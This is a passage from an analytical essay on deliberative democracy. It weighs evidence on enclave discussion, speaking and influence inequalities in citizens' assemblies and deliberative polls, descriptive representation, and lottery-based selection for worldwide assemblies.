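A larger experiment did compare separate and mixed groups, but it sorted people by opinion rather than disadvantage. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku, Finland, about immigration. They scored the answers on a 14-point scale, with higher scores for more favourable views, and left out people near the middle. The 207 participants formed 26 groups: ten of people who favoured immigration, five of people who opposed it, and eleven mixed groups with four people from each side. After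 a short factual briefing, a trained moderator led each discussion, which lasted about four hours including lunch. Participants had written rules to respect other opinions, give reasons and stay open to different views.

In the mixed groups, opponents of immigration became more favourable to it, moving from an average of 4.33 to 6.12, while supporters hardly moved. Opponents who talked only to one another also became more favourable, by 0.67 points. Only the supporters who met separately moved further in their original direction, and they moved slightly. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), the published version, concludes that rules for good deliberation can reduce the harm of talking only to like-minded people.

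That is a plausible reading, but every group had the rules, a moderator and the briefing, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The opponents who turned up were also milder than those who stayed away. People selected for strong answers tend to give slightly weaker ones the next time anyway, which could account for some of the 0.67.

Moderation is not obviously the better outcome. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues used results from a Finnish deliberation on immigration to dispute the usual view that moderating is good and polarizing suspect in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (2017). They found that participants who became more extreme had much the same social and psychological profiles as those who became more moderate. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that calling for the abolition of slavery was extreme in the United States in the early 1800s.

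Neither experiment lasted nearly as long as a counterpublic. The broadband panel met on three weekends and heard from outsiders throughout. A movement with its own journals and bookstores can last for decades, and its members may come to share an identity and opinions as well as a social position. Karpowitz and colleagues note that groups polarize most when they feel a common identity and meet regularly while cut off from competing views. They therefore recommend separate discussion only if contact with the wider public comes both before and after it. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael 2016) develops this into a design in which enclaves are one stage of a larger process, and illustrates it with a series of American dialogues on racism.

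### Many arenas feeding a common one

Many theorists of democracy now take a middle position. *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"* reports that Fraser's replacement of one public with several competing publics has become an established idea in deliberative democracy. Jane Mansbridge, John Dryzek and others later developed the theory of deliberative systems, judging a society's discussions as a whole. A one-sided protest meeting may still improve the system if it supplies an argument that others lacked. Mansbridge wrote that people with little power need to "oscillate between protected enclaves" and harsher settings where they can test their ideas. Separate groups may also keep testing an idea that a closely connected public would have dropped too early, as in the Zollman effect.

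Dryzek distinguishes public space, where people talk freely, from empowered space, where they make binding decisions. Public space influences empowered space through what he calls "transmission", which includes campaigns, arguments and personal contacts. A system can have excellent discussions in both spaces and still fail if little passes between them.

A concept is also most likely to be lost in transmission, because someone has to put it into terms that the decision-makers already use. The broadband panel recommended a low price and insisted on equal quality. If an official had reported only that the panel wanted cheap access, a city could have claimed to follow its advice while offering the poor a slow connection. In Fraser's example, officials who treat wife-beating as a matter for family law, social work and the psychology of deviance discuss the right events but leave out the claim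 that these events are part of a wider pattern of male dominance.

The housekeeper's complaint has reached a worldwide forum. In 2011 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers are represented, adopted a convention on domestic workers after domestic workers' groups from many countries had campaigned for it. One clause counts time when a worker must remain available in case the household calls her as hours of work, to the extent that national rules provide. This was a gain, and separate organizing helped to produce it. But the clause treats the complaint as a matter of working time, which leaves open whether a household may have someone permanently at its disposal if it pays for every hour.

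So it helps if members of the counterpublic can check the translation. They know what they meant and can object before the forum acts on a version they don't recognize. How well this works depends on their access to the forum, and spokespeople who have adopted the forum's vocabulary may miss errors in the translation.

### When the common forum is worldwide and final

Fraser's *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere* (2007) begins with the growing talk of a "global public sphere". Fraser writes that theorists of democracy have expected a public sphere to have a fair and inclusive process and enough political force to make public opinion count. In her 1990 essay, she called publics that only form opinions "weak" and those that also make decisions, such as parliaments, "strong". She also asked whether a central parliament should act as a "super-public" with authority over society's ground rules,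 but left the question open. In these terms, a long reflection with a binding result would be the strongest public yet, and everyone outside its decision-making body would belong to a weak one.

Counterpublics could probably still withdraw and regroup under such a forum if people kept the freedom and time to meet. The forum might even pay for separate sessions, as Abdullah and colleagues' design suggests. But its organizers would have to know which groups to convene. In early 1974 nobody could have convened a session for victims of sexual harassment, because hardly anyone recognized them as a group. Official sessions can therefore supplement the meetings people organize for themselves, but can't replace them.

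Agitation would suffer more, since it needs an audience that can still change its mind. Feminists had time to persuade others that domestic violence was a public matter because no earlier decision had permanently settled the question. A group that formed a year after a final decision could be right and persuade everyone, but still be unable to change what the decision had made irreversible.

Waiting longer reduces this risk, but only up to a point. Suppose a world has 100 serious complaints that no public has yet voiced. Ten more arise every century, as people invent new kinds of work and new ways of living together, and by the end of each century publics have voiced half of all the outstanding complaints, old and new. The backlog falls to 55 after one century and to about ten after ten centuries, and stays there. In this made-up case, a forum that closed after ten thousand years would miss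 about as many complaints as one that closed after a thousand. The later forum would miss fewer only if new complaints arose more slowly or publics voiced them faster.

A worldwide forum would also have no foreign audience. People ignored by their own society have often found a hearing abroad. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery in Maryland, spent almost two years lecturing in Britain and Ireland in the 1840s, and supporters there bought his legal freedom. A global forum could at first make it easier to be heard, because a housekeeper could bypass her own country's officials, as the campaigners of 2011 did. But if the forum misunderstood her, she would have nowhere else to go. The labour convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and any country can adopt stronger rules, so one country could still try out the idea that nobody should be permanently on call and let others see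 the results. Under a final worldwide settlement, a country could do this only if the settlement allowed it.

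## Who speaks and who persuades in citizens' assemblies?

People of unequal standing will have to talk to one another in a common forum, no matter how it is linked to separate ones. In the 1990s the political scientist Lynn Sanders and the philosopher Iris Marion Young predicted who would be at a disadvantage there.

Sanders argued in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that some citizens are better than others at putting their case in the reasoned terms that deliberation rewards, and that listeners ignore some people however good their reasons are. Young added that the norms of orderly discussion come from particular social groups and favour formal, general and calm speech. The housekeeper who angrily describes one midnight call may seem less reasonable than her employer, who talks evenly about flexible working. Both theorists wanted forums to accept other kinds of speech. Sanders recommended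 testimony, in which people describe their own experience in their own way, and Young recommended greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. Sanders also doubted that deliberation could produce the equality it depends on. She thought that without a wider commitment to equality, more deliberation could make a society less democratic.

Much of the later evidence comes from mini-publics, groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss a public question. A citizens' assembly typically meets over several weekends and votes on recommendations. A deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, usually lasts a few days. Participants read a balanced briefing, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. They fill in the same private questionnaire before and after, and they don't have to reach a joint decision.

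### Four ways to measure a hearing

Researchers have studied who attends, who speaks, whose points other people take up, and who changes the outcome. Equality on one of these measures doesn't guarantee equality on the next. The housekeeper might attend every session and say nothing, or speak for exactly her share of the time without anyone taking up her points. The others might discuss her point at length and still reach the conclusion they would have reached without it. She might also change everyone's mind with one brief comment.

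### Gender and voting rules in groups of five

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested the prediction about speaking time with 470 people in 94 groups of five. They varied the number of women from none to five and rolled dice to decide whether a group would decide by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose the most just way to share money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The options ranged from letting everyone keep their own earnings to dividing the total equally. The groups had no moderator and talked for about 25 minutes on average. Afterwards, each member privately named the most influential person.

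If everyone had talked equally, each person would have taken 20% of the time. The table shows the average share per person.

| Women in the group | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 20.5% | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 21.6% | 16.6% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 24.0% | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 28.9% | 20.4% | 18.3% |

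Women spoke significantly less than men in five of these eight conditions, and the other three showed no significant difference. Under majority rule, women spoke as much as men only when they made up four of the five members. Under unanimity, the gap was small in groups with few women and widest in groups of four women and one man.

Karpowitz and colleagues explain this by what each rule leads people to expect. When a decision needs every vote, the group can't overlook anyone, so people in a small minority have more reason to speak than under majority rule, where the others can decide without them. But unanimity encourages a lone man to speak as much as a lone woman, and he starts from a stronger position.

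The votes for most influential member followed a similar pattern. In groups with one or two women, a woman received the most votes 13% of the time under majority rule and 25% under unanimity, compared with about 28% expected if sex had made no difference. Under majority rule, no woman who was the only one in her group received the most votes. In groups with three or four women, the figures were 73% under majority rule and 53% under unanimity, compared with an expected 70% or so.

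Interruptions are a sign of how listeners take up what a speaker says. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, the interruptions they met were on balance negative. These women then lost influence in other people's eyes and in their own. When decisions had to be unanimous, or when women were many, the interruptions were on balance positive. Groups in which women had more authority also made decisions that were more generous to the poor. The groups were deciding what a just distribution would be, so their answers to a moral question varied with how much authority women had.

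The experiment is strong evidence that rules matter, but weaker evidence about exactly how they matter. Each cell of the table is based on six to ten groups. The groups with three women and majority rule don't fit the explanation well, since women were the majority and still spoke much less than men. All the participants were white, non-Hispanic Americans, and nobody knows whether the same rule would help, for example, a single working-class member.

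### Juries and other groups without much support

Critics of deliberation drew much of their early evidence from juries. In a 1983 experiment with mock juries, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington found that people changed their views more during discussion when they had to reach a unanimous verdict. They also found that men and people of higher class and education spoke more often. Kim's *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* cites a 2024 study in which jurors of colour changed their minds more often than white jurors, which altered verdicts. They may have given in to pressure, or they may have listened better.

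The few results from poorer countries are similar. In a field experiment on public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, well-educated discussion leaders strongly influenced less educated participants. In village assemblies in South India, women were at a disadvantage in setting the agenda. Speaking time alone doesn't capture this disadvantage, because a woman may speak at length about roads but be unable to get water onto the agenda.

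Juries and village meetings lack most of the support that mini-publics provide, such as balanced briefings, experts who answer questions, and facilitators. *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)* (Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2016) therefore warns against drawing large conclusions about mini-publics from jury research.

### Class and argument at EuroPolis

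EuroPolis brought a random sample of 348 EU citizens to Brussels for three days in May 2009, with trained facilitators and simultaneous translation. Gerber and colleagues scored 944 speeches about immigration from 13 of its 25 groups. They recorded whether each participant had, at least once, given a sophisticated justification, appealed to the common good, shown explicit respect for other people's arguments, shown explicit respect for migrants, asked a question, and told a personal story.

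One participant in ten did all six, and 28% combined sophisticated reasons with respectful listening. This was better than sceptics had predicted, and women scored no lower than men. But working-class participants scored lower than others, mainly in Central and Eastern Europe and, to a lesser extent, in Spain and Portugal. Working-class participants from Central and Eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justifications at all. Gerber and colleagues tentatively attributed the gap to inexperience with European politics, because it was smaller for Southern Europeans, whose countries had been in the EU for longer.

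Storytelling was the easiest standard to meet, as Young might have hoped. But the people who gave the most sophisticated reasons also tended to tell stories. Welcoming stories therefore makes it easier for more people to take part, but skilled speakers keep their advantage because they can use both stories and reasons.

The scores also depend on a particular idea of good speech, which is what Young objected to. The index gives more credit for mentioning the interests of the world than those of one's own country, and it scores the structure of an argument regardless of whether its premises are true. Someone with a low score spoke differently from the ideal deliberator but may still have known something the others didn't. Some of that knowledge may have gone unspoken, since participants with lower scores were more likely to report keeping thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would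 react. This modest correlation (−0.28) fits Dotson's account of speakers who limit what they say to what their audience can take in.

Several studies that Kim cites found that politicians score higher on such an index than ordinary citizens. One of these, by Mockler, examined Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014 and seated 33 politicians alongside 66 citizens. Ireland's next assembly, which began in 2016 and is best known for its work on abortion, had no politician members. Excluding politicians removes one group of practised speakers, but well-educated citizens remain.

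### Whose views do groups move towards?

Skilled speakers may or may not get their way. The researchers who developed deliberative polling tested this by pooling 21 polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Eighteen of the polls took place in Britain, the United States or across the EU, and the others in China, Australia and Bulgaria. The researchers placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. For each group and issue, they then calculated

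*D* = *r* × (group's average after − group's average before),

where *r* is +1 if the advantaged members' average started above the group's and −1 if it started below. A positive *D* means that the group moved towards the opinion its advantaged members had held at the start. The researchers called this "domination", and they calculated it separately for men, for better-educated people, for richer people, and for people with all three advantages.

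They found very little of it. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, groups moved towards the advantaged 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the kind of advantage. The average *D* was always within 0.015 of zero. Participants still changed their answers, by about 0.2 on average. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further on each separate kind of advantage.

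Kim studied both speaking and outcomes in *Shaping Our Future*, an online deliberative poll of young Americans in 2021. The participants, most of them recruited through colleges, discussed electoral reform on the first day, and a climate jobs programme and economic inequality on the second. On the first day, 61 of 589 people never spoke. The odds of silence were almost four times as high for people with less education as for those studying for a bachelor's degree. Men spoke for 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, allowing for race and education. White participants spoke for 22% longer than participants of colour on the first day and 27% longer on the second. The published margins of error for these estimates are too narrow because the statistical model treats seconds of speech much like separate events, but the larger gaps would probably remain under a more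 cautious method.

In a group of ten with four men, a 34% difference raises the men's share of the talk from 40% to about 47%, and a 54% difference raises it to just over half. But the groups' opinions didn't follow the men's nearly as closely. Kim tried eleven definitions of advantage, and groups moved towards the advantaged in 48% to 58% of cases. The highest figure was for white men with more than a bachelor's degree. Kim fairly concludes that the advantaged didn't consistently dominate, though ten of the eleven figures are above half. Because the definitions overlap, those ten are much weaker evidence than ten separate results would be. There may still be a small pull towards the advantaged, though the larger set of polls didn't find one.

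Men likely persuaded only slightly more than women, despite talking much more, partly because they disagreed with one another. If two men argue for a wealth tax and two argue against it, the effects of their extra speaking time on the group's average view largely cancel out. Unequal speaking time will distort an outcome more when the people who talk most share an interest or an assumption, as employers might when the subject is live-in housekeepers. An average over 139 mostly unrelated issues could hide a few on which that happened.

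### When is influence a form of domination?

A group can move towards its advantaged members' opinion for good reasons. In a Japanese deliberative poll in 2011, support for replacing the state pension with individually invested funds fell from 69% to 29%, apparently because participants realized they would have to bear the investment risk themselves. If better-educated members had been more doubtful from the start, *D* would have recorded domination, even if everyone else had only learned something about pensions. Gerber and colleagues similarly see no problem if advantaged people's better arguments persuade others, so long as the advantaged also listen and are willing to change their minds.

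The measure can also miss domination. For example, ten people might rate how wrong it is to keep someone permanently on call. One of them has lived that way and rates it at 0.9, while the other nine rate it at 0.2, so the average is 0.27. She explains her rating, but nobody understands her and nobody's rating changes, so *D* is zero. If the right answer is 0.8, which a group that understood her would have settled on, the average is too low by 0.53, but *D* still indicates a perfectly fair discussion.

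In groups where one side is much larger, *D* can even point the wrong way. Suppose two disadvantaged members move 0.4 towards eight advantaged ones, and the eight move 0.2 towards the two. The group's average shifts by

(2 × 0.4 − 8 × 0.2) / 10 = −0.08,

which counts as the opposite of domination, although each disadvantaged member gave up twice as much ground. This did little to distort the 21 polls, because the two sides were usually about equal in size. It would matter for small minorities, who are the people the objection to centralized inquiry is most concerned with.

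To settle whether a group deliberated well, we would need to compare its final opinion with the one its members would hold with unlimited information and thought. The study of the 21 polls defines this benchmark and acknowledges that nobody can observe it. It infers good deliberation from the fact that groups didn't move towards the views of their advantaged members more often than not, as they should have if social pressure alone were at work. That is reasonable evidence that social pressure wasn't the main cause of the changes. It can't show that participants weighed the arguments well, since people who all lacked the same concept could also change their minds in no particular direction.

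### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. Researchers have found inequality mostly in speaking, while the strongest evidence of equality concerns outcomes. The remaining disagreement probably reflects differences between the events, though hardly any study has varied one feature of an event at a time.

Facilitation is the most obvious of these. The five-person groups in the American experiment had no moderator, while EuroPolis had trained ones. But a moderator helps only with the problems she is looking for, and Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often care more about airing different views than about who airs them. The 2021 poll of young Americans used an automated moderator with a visible queue and a 45-second limit on each turn. The limit prevented long speeches, but people still had to put themselves in the queue,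 and some did so far more often than others. Groups could also vote to move on from a topic, so a satisfied majority could end the discussion before a hesitant member had joined the queue.

The decision rule also matters, though less obviously. Deliberative polls ask participants to make up their own minds and discourage shows of hands, so people have less to gain by winning and less reason to conform than jurors, who have to produce a verdict. The near-zero results therefore come from a format without a collective decision, but a forum that has to announce a final answer must make one. It could separate discussion from the decision by starting with small groups and ending with a private vote, but someone would still have to turn the discussions into the options on the ballot.

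Speaking time also varied with topic and group composition. On the second day of the 2021 poll, among participants who spoke, those with less education spoke for longer than those studying for a bachelor's degree. This may be because climate jobs and inequality were closer to their lives than electoral reform, or because they had grown used to the format. Researchers often suggest that politics is seen as a masculine subject and that women would speak more about child care, but the five-person experiment couldn't test this because it had only one topic. Women in that experiment talked longest in groups with no men, which supports Fraser's case for separate arenas.

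### Whether new ideas get through

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two online deliberative polls run with the technology company Meta. The first, in 2022, covered 32 countries and 19 languages, making it one of the closest approximations so far to a worldwide discussion. They asked whether people were reconsidering or only drifting towards the middle. If three people who rate a proposal at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 end at 4, 5 and 6, they are closer together but in the same order. If they end at 7, 5 and 6, they are just as close, but the former sceptic is now the strongest supporter. Goyal and colleagues measured this reshuffling with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of people and equals 1 when no pair has changed places.

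Participants changed places in the range of opinion more than a control group that only answered the surveys, on 97% of the questions in the 2022 poll and 93% in a second poll in 2023. This counts against the idea that discussion merely brings opinions closer together. But the analysis left out people's identities by design, so it can't show whether the sceptics who changed places had been listening to professors or cleaners.

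Goyal and colleagues also used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the 2021 American poll. Groups tended to move towards positions that their members had voiced support for, and this link was stronger when the statements were well justified, but not when they contained something new. This is discouraging for anyone with an unfamiliar idea, because people often have new ideas before anyone has worked out a good justification for them. The pattern is a correlation, however, and "new" meant only that nobody in the group had already made the point. A widely published argument could therefore count as new, and the idea that permanent availability is a wrong in itself might never have come up.

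If a new kind of wrong had come up in discussion, the surveys would probably have missed it, because every study of opinion change relies on questions written before the discussion began. A poll about working conditions in early 1974 could have covered pay, hours and promotion, and accurately recorded every change in women's opinions, without showing that some women had begun to see such a wrong. Measuring speaking time has the same limitation, since a group can give the housekeeper her full ten minutes and mistakenly conclude that she wants shorter hours. A better test would be to have each listener restate her point and then ask her whether they had got it right. None of the studies described here did this, and none had an independent way to tell which moral opinions were correct.

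### From a weekend to many generations

These studies are good evidence that careful design can keep the advantaged from steering a short discussion of a fixed question. A worldwide inquiry would have centuries to improve on those designs. It could run thousands of trials of different voting rules and facilitators, in many languages, and learn more in a decade than political scientists have since 1997. Practice might also narrow some gaps, if Gerber and colleagues are right that inexperience held back working-class Eastern Europeans.

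But time could make other gaps wider. Participants in these events were mostly strangers who went home after a few days. People who deliberate together for years acquire reputations, allies and a shared vocabulary, and newcomers then have to be heard by people who already know whom they trust. Small biases could also add up. The 21 polls found an average shift of less than 0.01 towards men's opinions, which is negligible after a weekend. If each generation started from the last one's conclusions and the shift always went in the same direction, everyone could eventually hold the view that men had started with. The polls give no reason to expect such consistency, but they were too brief to rule it out.

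The stakes would also be different. A deliberative poll usually produces only advice, so a wealthy participant loses little by being generous. In a forum whose answer would bind everyone permanently, powerful people would have every reason to prepare, coordinate and send their best speakers. They might face people who had never attended a public meeting. At EuroPolis, all the participants came from the European Union and had a trained facilitator and an interpreter, yet differences of class and region were enough to leave one group of them offering no sophisticated justifications at all.

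## Can choosing the right participants fill the gaps?

If a forum lacks some group's experience, the obvious remedy is to bring in members of that group. Political theorists call this descriptive representation, where people who share a group's defining characteristics or experiences represent it. Organizers of citizens' assemblies try to achieve it for many groups at once by drawing lots. A worldwide inquiry could do the same, but a body small enough to hold a discussion would have to represent the experience of eight billion people.

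### Why presence might matter

Many democratic theorists used to reject descriptive representation, the idea that representatives should resemble their constituents. They judged a representative by what she did for her constituents. The political theorist Anne Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, calls this a "politics of ideas", in which an assembly is fair if its opinions match the voters'. This works as long as representatives only carry out a programme that voters have already approved. But people also want representatives who think for themselves and respond to good arguments, and the decisions of such representatives can't be known in advance. Their judgment will depend partly on how they have lived, so it matters if they have all lived similar lives. A long reflection is an extreme case, because its participants are there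 to change their minds.

Mansbridge (1999) argues in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that descriptive representation also has drawbacks, and that whether its benefits outweigh them depends on the circumstances. She distinguishes voting from deliberation. A right-handed politician can vote for left-handers' known interests if she fears losing their support. But in a discussion about the design of surgical instruments, a left-hander may raise problems that nobody else would think of.

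Mansbridge thinks descriptive representation is most valuable in four situations, one of which is mistrust between groups. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh, a sympathetic man, suggested new wording for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed ban on sex discrimination in the US Constitution. The amendment's supporters, who distrusted him and his staff, rejected the wording as too weak. Mansbridge believes that a progressive woman senator might have persuaded them, and that the clearer wording would probably have saved the amendment. Nobody can check that, but the case shows how mistrust can lead people to reject a suggestion before they have properly considered it.

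Another is when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and candidates haven't yet taken positions on them. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. A colleague had amended an unrelated bill to renew the design patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag. She objected and persuaded enough senators to reverse themselves. Mansbridge thinks that without her the measure would have passed unnoticed.

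The other two situations are a history of treating a group as unfit to rule and a group's doubts about the government's legitimacy. These matter less to an inquiry that aims at knowledge, although listeners who are used to seeing a group's members in authority may find those members more credible.

### Perspectives and the charge of essentialism

Critics object that descriptive representation is essentialist, meaning it treats all members of a group as sharing one nature. Mansbridge considers this its most serious drawback. The idea that only women can represent women suggests that any woman can represent all women, and it can hide minorities within the group. It also implies that women can't represent men.

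Iris Marion Young answers by distinguishing three things a person might represent, most fully in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). Interests are what people need to achieve their aims. Opinions are their judgments about what is right or what ought to happen. A social perspective is the experience, knowledge and set of questions that come with a position in society. Two live-in housekeepers may have different interests, because one wants more paid hours and the other wants fewer. They may have opposite opinions about regulating household work. But if someone proposes a limit on working hours, both are likely to ask what happens when the baby cries at two in the morning. On Young's view, people in similar positions tend to start reasoning from similar experience and questions, but can still reach different conclusions.

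Young also borrowed Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of a "series", a group of people, such as those waiting for the same bus, who are connected by their situation and need not share an identity. The political scientist Drude Dahlerup, in a comment published with Phillips's lectures, finds the comparison too weak because every known culture gives the word "woman" meanings that structure people's whole lives. Phillips sides with Young, arguing that people who refuse to use group categories at all can't describe disadvantages that work through those categories. When she and Asenbaum discussed the charge in a later interview, Phillips said critics overplay the risks.

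Mansbridge bases the case for including a group on its history. She would ask whether something in the present system keeps its numbers down, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have deliberately kept them out. The case for special measures ends if those barriers disappear. This answers the charge that descriptive representation assumes groups have a permanent nature. Organizers still have to decide which groups to include.

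Being present also doesn't ensure that people speak up. After the 1997 British election, the share of women in Parliament doubled from about 9% to 18%, mostly because the Labour Party had tried to select more of them. The new Labour government then decided to end special benefits for single parents. Phillips asks what right the new members had to oppose this as women, since voters had elected them to represent Labour. People chosen by lot are freer in this respect because they don't owe their seats to a party.

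### From invitation to final draw

Organizers usually fill a citizens' assembly in four steps. The numbers below are invented, except the response rate, which falls within the 2% to 5% that *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives as typical.

1. The organizers invite 10,000 people at random. Of these, 3,000 are university graduates.
2. Three hundred people volunteer, 180 of them graduates.
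3. The organizers set quotas, which are upper and lower limits for traits such as gender, age and education. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, and exactly 12 graduates to match their 30% share of the population.
4. A computer program randomly draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

A graduate who volunteers has a 12/180 chance of selection, or about 7%, while a non-graduate who volunteers has a 28/120 chance, or about 23%. This difference offsets the graduates' higher rate of volunteering, so 0.4% of the people invited from each group get a seat (12 of 3,000 graduates and 28 of 7,000 non-graduates). However, all 28 non-graduates come from the 1.7% of invited non-graduates who volunteered. The quota can't make them resemble the people who didn't volunteer, who would probably include the housekeeper with no free evenings.

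The final draw is difficult because a panel has to satisfy many quotas at once. The British Sortition Foundation used an older program that added one person at a time and tried to avoid breaking a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on data from ten assemblies, and in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats. Their average chance was 6.4%, but the least likely volunteer to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03%.

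Their own program, LEXIMIN, works out a fair lottery over whole panels, then draws one panel from it. It makes the lowest of any person's chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Instead of listing every possible panel, it starts with a few, finds the fairest way to divide the probability among them, and adds another panel only when that would make the result fairer. In the largest pool, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 assemblies.

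This is fairer to volunteers but does little for marginalized groups. The volunteers whom the old program rarely selected tended to have several traits that were over-represented in the pool, and a better draw still can't select people who never joined the pool.

Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations. A panel of 20 women from cities and 20 men from the countryside is half female and half rural, but has no rural women. Flanigan and colleagues found that, in their largest pool, both programs represented such combinations with about the same accuracy. They also describe how their method could represent them better. But organizers have to think of a trait before they can measure it or set a quota for it.

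### How small groups disappear

Suppose organizers could draw people purely at random and everyone accepted. A group that makes up a share *p* of humanity would still be entirely missing from a body of *n* people with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 100 people are chosen at random, the chance that none of them belongs to a group making up 1% of the population is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Domestic workers make up roughly 1% of the world's population, since the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that there were about 76 million of them. If a third of them live with their employers, the chance that the body contains no live-in domestic worker is about 72%.

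| Group's share of humanity | Chance that a body of 100 has no member | Size needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Size needed for a 95% chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | about 60 | about 125 |
| 1% | 37% | about 300 | about 630 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 | about 6,300 |

The last column matters because one member may not be enough. In theory, everyone else could learn the missing fact from a single person, but Mansbridge gives four reasons why a disadvantaged group usually needs more than one member present. Several members can work out new ideas together. They may be more willing to voice an unpopular view, and better able to convince others that the view is widely shared. They can spread out among committees. Most importantly, they can disagree with one another, which shows everyone else that the group has more than one opinion.

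Moseley-Braun did succeed alone, but she was an experienced politician addressing the whole Senate about a symbol that everyone recognized. The housekeeper would have a harder task. If a body of 100 splits into groups of ten, only nine people hear her directly. She also has to explain a wrong that has no agreed name, and the experiments on gender and voting rules found that a lone member of a group may speak less than her share.

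Combined traits make the numbers worse. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education, three attitudes to the subject and six regions already give

2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 432

combinations, more than four for each seat in a body of 100. Phillips notes that categories can also keep dividing, as "Asian" divides into Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi. These divisions can affect what a body discusses. Mansbridge describes a commission of 16 in Illinois that debated moving the burden of proof about consent in rape cases from the victim to the accused. Black women had particular reasons for concern, given the history of lynching and racism in the police. The commission had one Black woman, and Mansbridge could not tell how deeply it discussed those concerns, if at all.

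A long inquiry could make it less likely that a small group is left out by repeatedly drawing a new assembly. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that none of its members are selected in ten separate draws of 100 people is only about one in 23,000. But if one member serves in each of ten successive assemblies, the ten never meet. Each has to start alone, unless the group can prepare them through its own meetings.

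### The worldwide assemblies of 2021 and 2026

In 2021 organizers tried selecting members by lot for a global assembly on the climate and ecological crisis. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they first drew 100 places at random from a NASA database of population density and recruited a community organization as close as possible to each. They then chose the members in a second lottery, which balanced geography, age, gender, education and attitude to climate change, according to Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. Ninety-eight people took part in 20 online sessions totaling 68 hours.

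The result was impressive on the traits that organizers measured. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reported that 60% of the members came from Asia and 17% from Africa, half were women, and 70% earned $10 a day or less. About a third did not think the climate was in crisis. Few international meetings have had a majority of members this poor.

Local organizations made this possible by reaching people whom a letter or an email would probably have missed. But they added another filter, since a recruiter can only approach people she can find. Members who didn't speak English needed interpreters. If a member's complaint has no settled name even in her own language, her interpreter has to choose one, and the other members may never learn that the interpreter chose it.

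Outside researchers examined the assembly's diversity, facilitation, inequalities of power and influence on climate policy in the *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* (2023). One difficulty they noted was that some participants understood their task as learning. Presence may therefore not be enough, because someone who believes she has come to be taught may listen carefully to the experts for 68 hours and never tell them that they have left something out. She is then even further from Medina's ideal of an inquirer than an informant is, because nobody is asking her anything.

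The organizers planned a larger successor. At the successor's launch, Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a more democratic world order, reported that the core assembly would have 300 members. The assembly that met from January to March 2026, on food and climate, had 105 places and held 14 three-hour online sessions. In a purely random draw, this reduction would raise the chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the population from about 5% to 35%. In the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, the organizers defend the smaller size by saying that it allows better and more intimate conversation. They also encourage people to hold their own community assemblies, which can include many more participants but do not select them by lot.

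Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* reports that one member in 2026 was Abraham Jayariyu, a leader of the Wayúu people of northern Colombia. Fewer than one in 5,000 people worldwide are Wayúu, so a purely random draw of 105 people would have had at most about a 2% chance of including any of them. There are so many small peoples that some will always be present, but most will be absent, and no particular one is guaranteed a seat.

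### Proportional seats or guaranteed ones

Organizers could reserve seats for small groups. Mansbridge supports this for deliberation when a useful perspective would otherwise be missing, but for votes on conflicting interests she wants each group's power to match its numbers. These aims soon conflict. Suppose a body of 100 guarantees three seats to each of 20 separate groups, and each group makes up 1% of humanity. Together, a fifth of the world's people would hold 60 seats, leaving 40 for everyone else.

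One solution is to over-represent small groups in the discussion and correct for it in the vote. In this example, each of the 60 members would have a third of a vote and each of the other 40 would have two votes, which restores the 20:80 split. The small groups would then have a better chance to explain themselves, without the power to impose their conclusions. But their members might resent each having one-sixth as much voting power as the other participants. The arrangement also helps them only if the others listen, because if nobody has understood the housekeepers, they will lose the vote by the same margin as before.

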